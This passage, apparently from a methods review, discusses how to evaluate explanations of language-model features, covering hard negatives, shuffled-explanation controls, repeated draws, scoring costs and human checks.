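The activating texts should come from the whole range of activation strengths. As Paulo and colleagues point out, a test containing only strong activations would never show that an explanation fails on weaker ones. One tested solution is to draw equally from each tenth of the range, as their detection test does.

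The texts that don't activate the feature should include both random texts and hard negatives. Random texts show how often an explanation fails in ordinary use, while hard negatives show whether it separates the feature from similar ones. Researchers should report the two results in separate columns, because an explanation looks much less precise on hard negatives than on ordinary text. When comparing two explanations, they should test both on the combined set of hard negatives. Otherwise one explanation could score higher just because its own hard negatives were easier. Ma and colleagues have tested hard negatives, but pooling them is only a suggestion.

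### Controls and repeated draws

The next step is to run the same test without the right explanation. Chen recommends publishing each score beside the best score that any rule gets on the same items without using an explanation. The score counts as evidence for the explanation only if it is higher than the rule's and drops to the rule's level or below when the scorer is given shuffled explanations.

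For fuzzing, it is possible to calculate how much a clue in the layout is worth. If the clue appears in a share *p* of the activating texts and a share *q* of the silent ones, the best rule that uses only this clue has a balanced accuracy of

$$\frac{1 + |p - q|}{2}$$

If the middle token were marked in 96% of activating texts and in no silent ones, a rule that checked only for that mark could score 0.98. If the mark were equally common in both, the rule could do no better than 0.5, so one remedy is to place marks in silent texts according to the same pattern as in activating texts. Chen proved that this would work but has not built such a test. The corresponding fix for simulation, cutting passages at random positions, has been tried on 49 features and works.

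Even a vague explanation can easily beat a control that uses shuffled explanations. Using the explanation of a similar feature instead would make the control harder to beat. McCann's discrimination score does something close to this, but it is also only a proposal.

The researcher should repeat the test on several random draws and report an interval around each score. Scoring the same explanation on new test texts measures the error in the score, while giving the explainer new examples measures how consistent it is. Van der Ben and colleagues changed the texts and the examples at once, so their figures don't separate the two sources of variation, except in cases like the algebra feature, where the explanation happened to stay the same.

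Evaluators should score explanations of the same feature on the same texts in each draw. An unusually hard draw then lowers the scores of any two explanations being compared, so the difference between them is more stable than either score. A developer choosing one of 25 candidates also needs an interval for this difference. If it includes zero, the choice depends partly on chance.

### What scoring costs

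Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each. The prices are now out of date, but the ratios are still informative:

| Score | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one pass | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

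Embedding scores cost about $50. The strongest closed models couldn't be used for one-pass simulation because their developers didn't release the token probabilities it needs. Detection scores were similar with both scorers, so the cheaper one is good enough, but simulation scores improved with the more expensive one. The real cost gap between simulation and detection may therefore be larger than either column shows.

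A weaker scorer can save money on FADE too, up to a point. Puri and colleagues compared ratings from GPT-4o mini and several open models with GPT-4o's. Llama-3.3-70B matched GPT-4o on 93% of the sentences that GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing the concept, more than GPT-4o mini did. For rare concepts, though, a rater's errors on unrelated sentences matter most. Llama-3.1-8B matched GPT-4o on 86% of the sentences that clearly express the concept, but it disagreed on 18% of the roughly 243,000 that GPT-4o rated as not expressing it. Those errors outnumber the 19,716 sentences that clearly do.

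At these prices, the protocol is affordable for a sample of features. Suppose a researcher compares two explanations for each of 500 features, using 200 texts per test and five draws. Detection with Llama would cost about $60, and the control with shuffled explanations another $60. Running FADE in each draw, at 2.8 cents per explanation, would add $140. Finding hard negatives would add a further expense, mostly for computing time.

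### Checking with people

A language model can misread a good explanation or accept a bad one for reasons that wouldn't convince a person, so people should check a random sample of the results. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, people rated how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts (700 in total, at least five per feature), on a scale from 1 for unrelated to 4 for a correct description of the activating tokens. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

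This is useful evidence that yes-or-no scores, which take less compute, are no worse than simulation when judged against human ratings. But ratings on texts where the feature fires can only measure recall. For a better check, researchers could mix activating texts of every strength with random texts and near misses, hide the activations, and ask people to predict which texts activate the feature. They could then compare people's precision and recall with the scorer's on the same texts.

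The work is manageable, since fifty explanations with 20 texts each need 1,000 judgements, which would take one person just under three hours at ten seconds each. Having three people judge each text would show how often they disagree. The raters shouldn't have written any of the explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison between experts and software is weaker because its raters had written some of them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues have shown how to run such a study for image models, using inputs from the whole activation range. For language-model features, a blind prediction test of this kind is still only a proposal.
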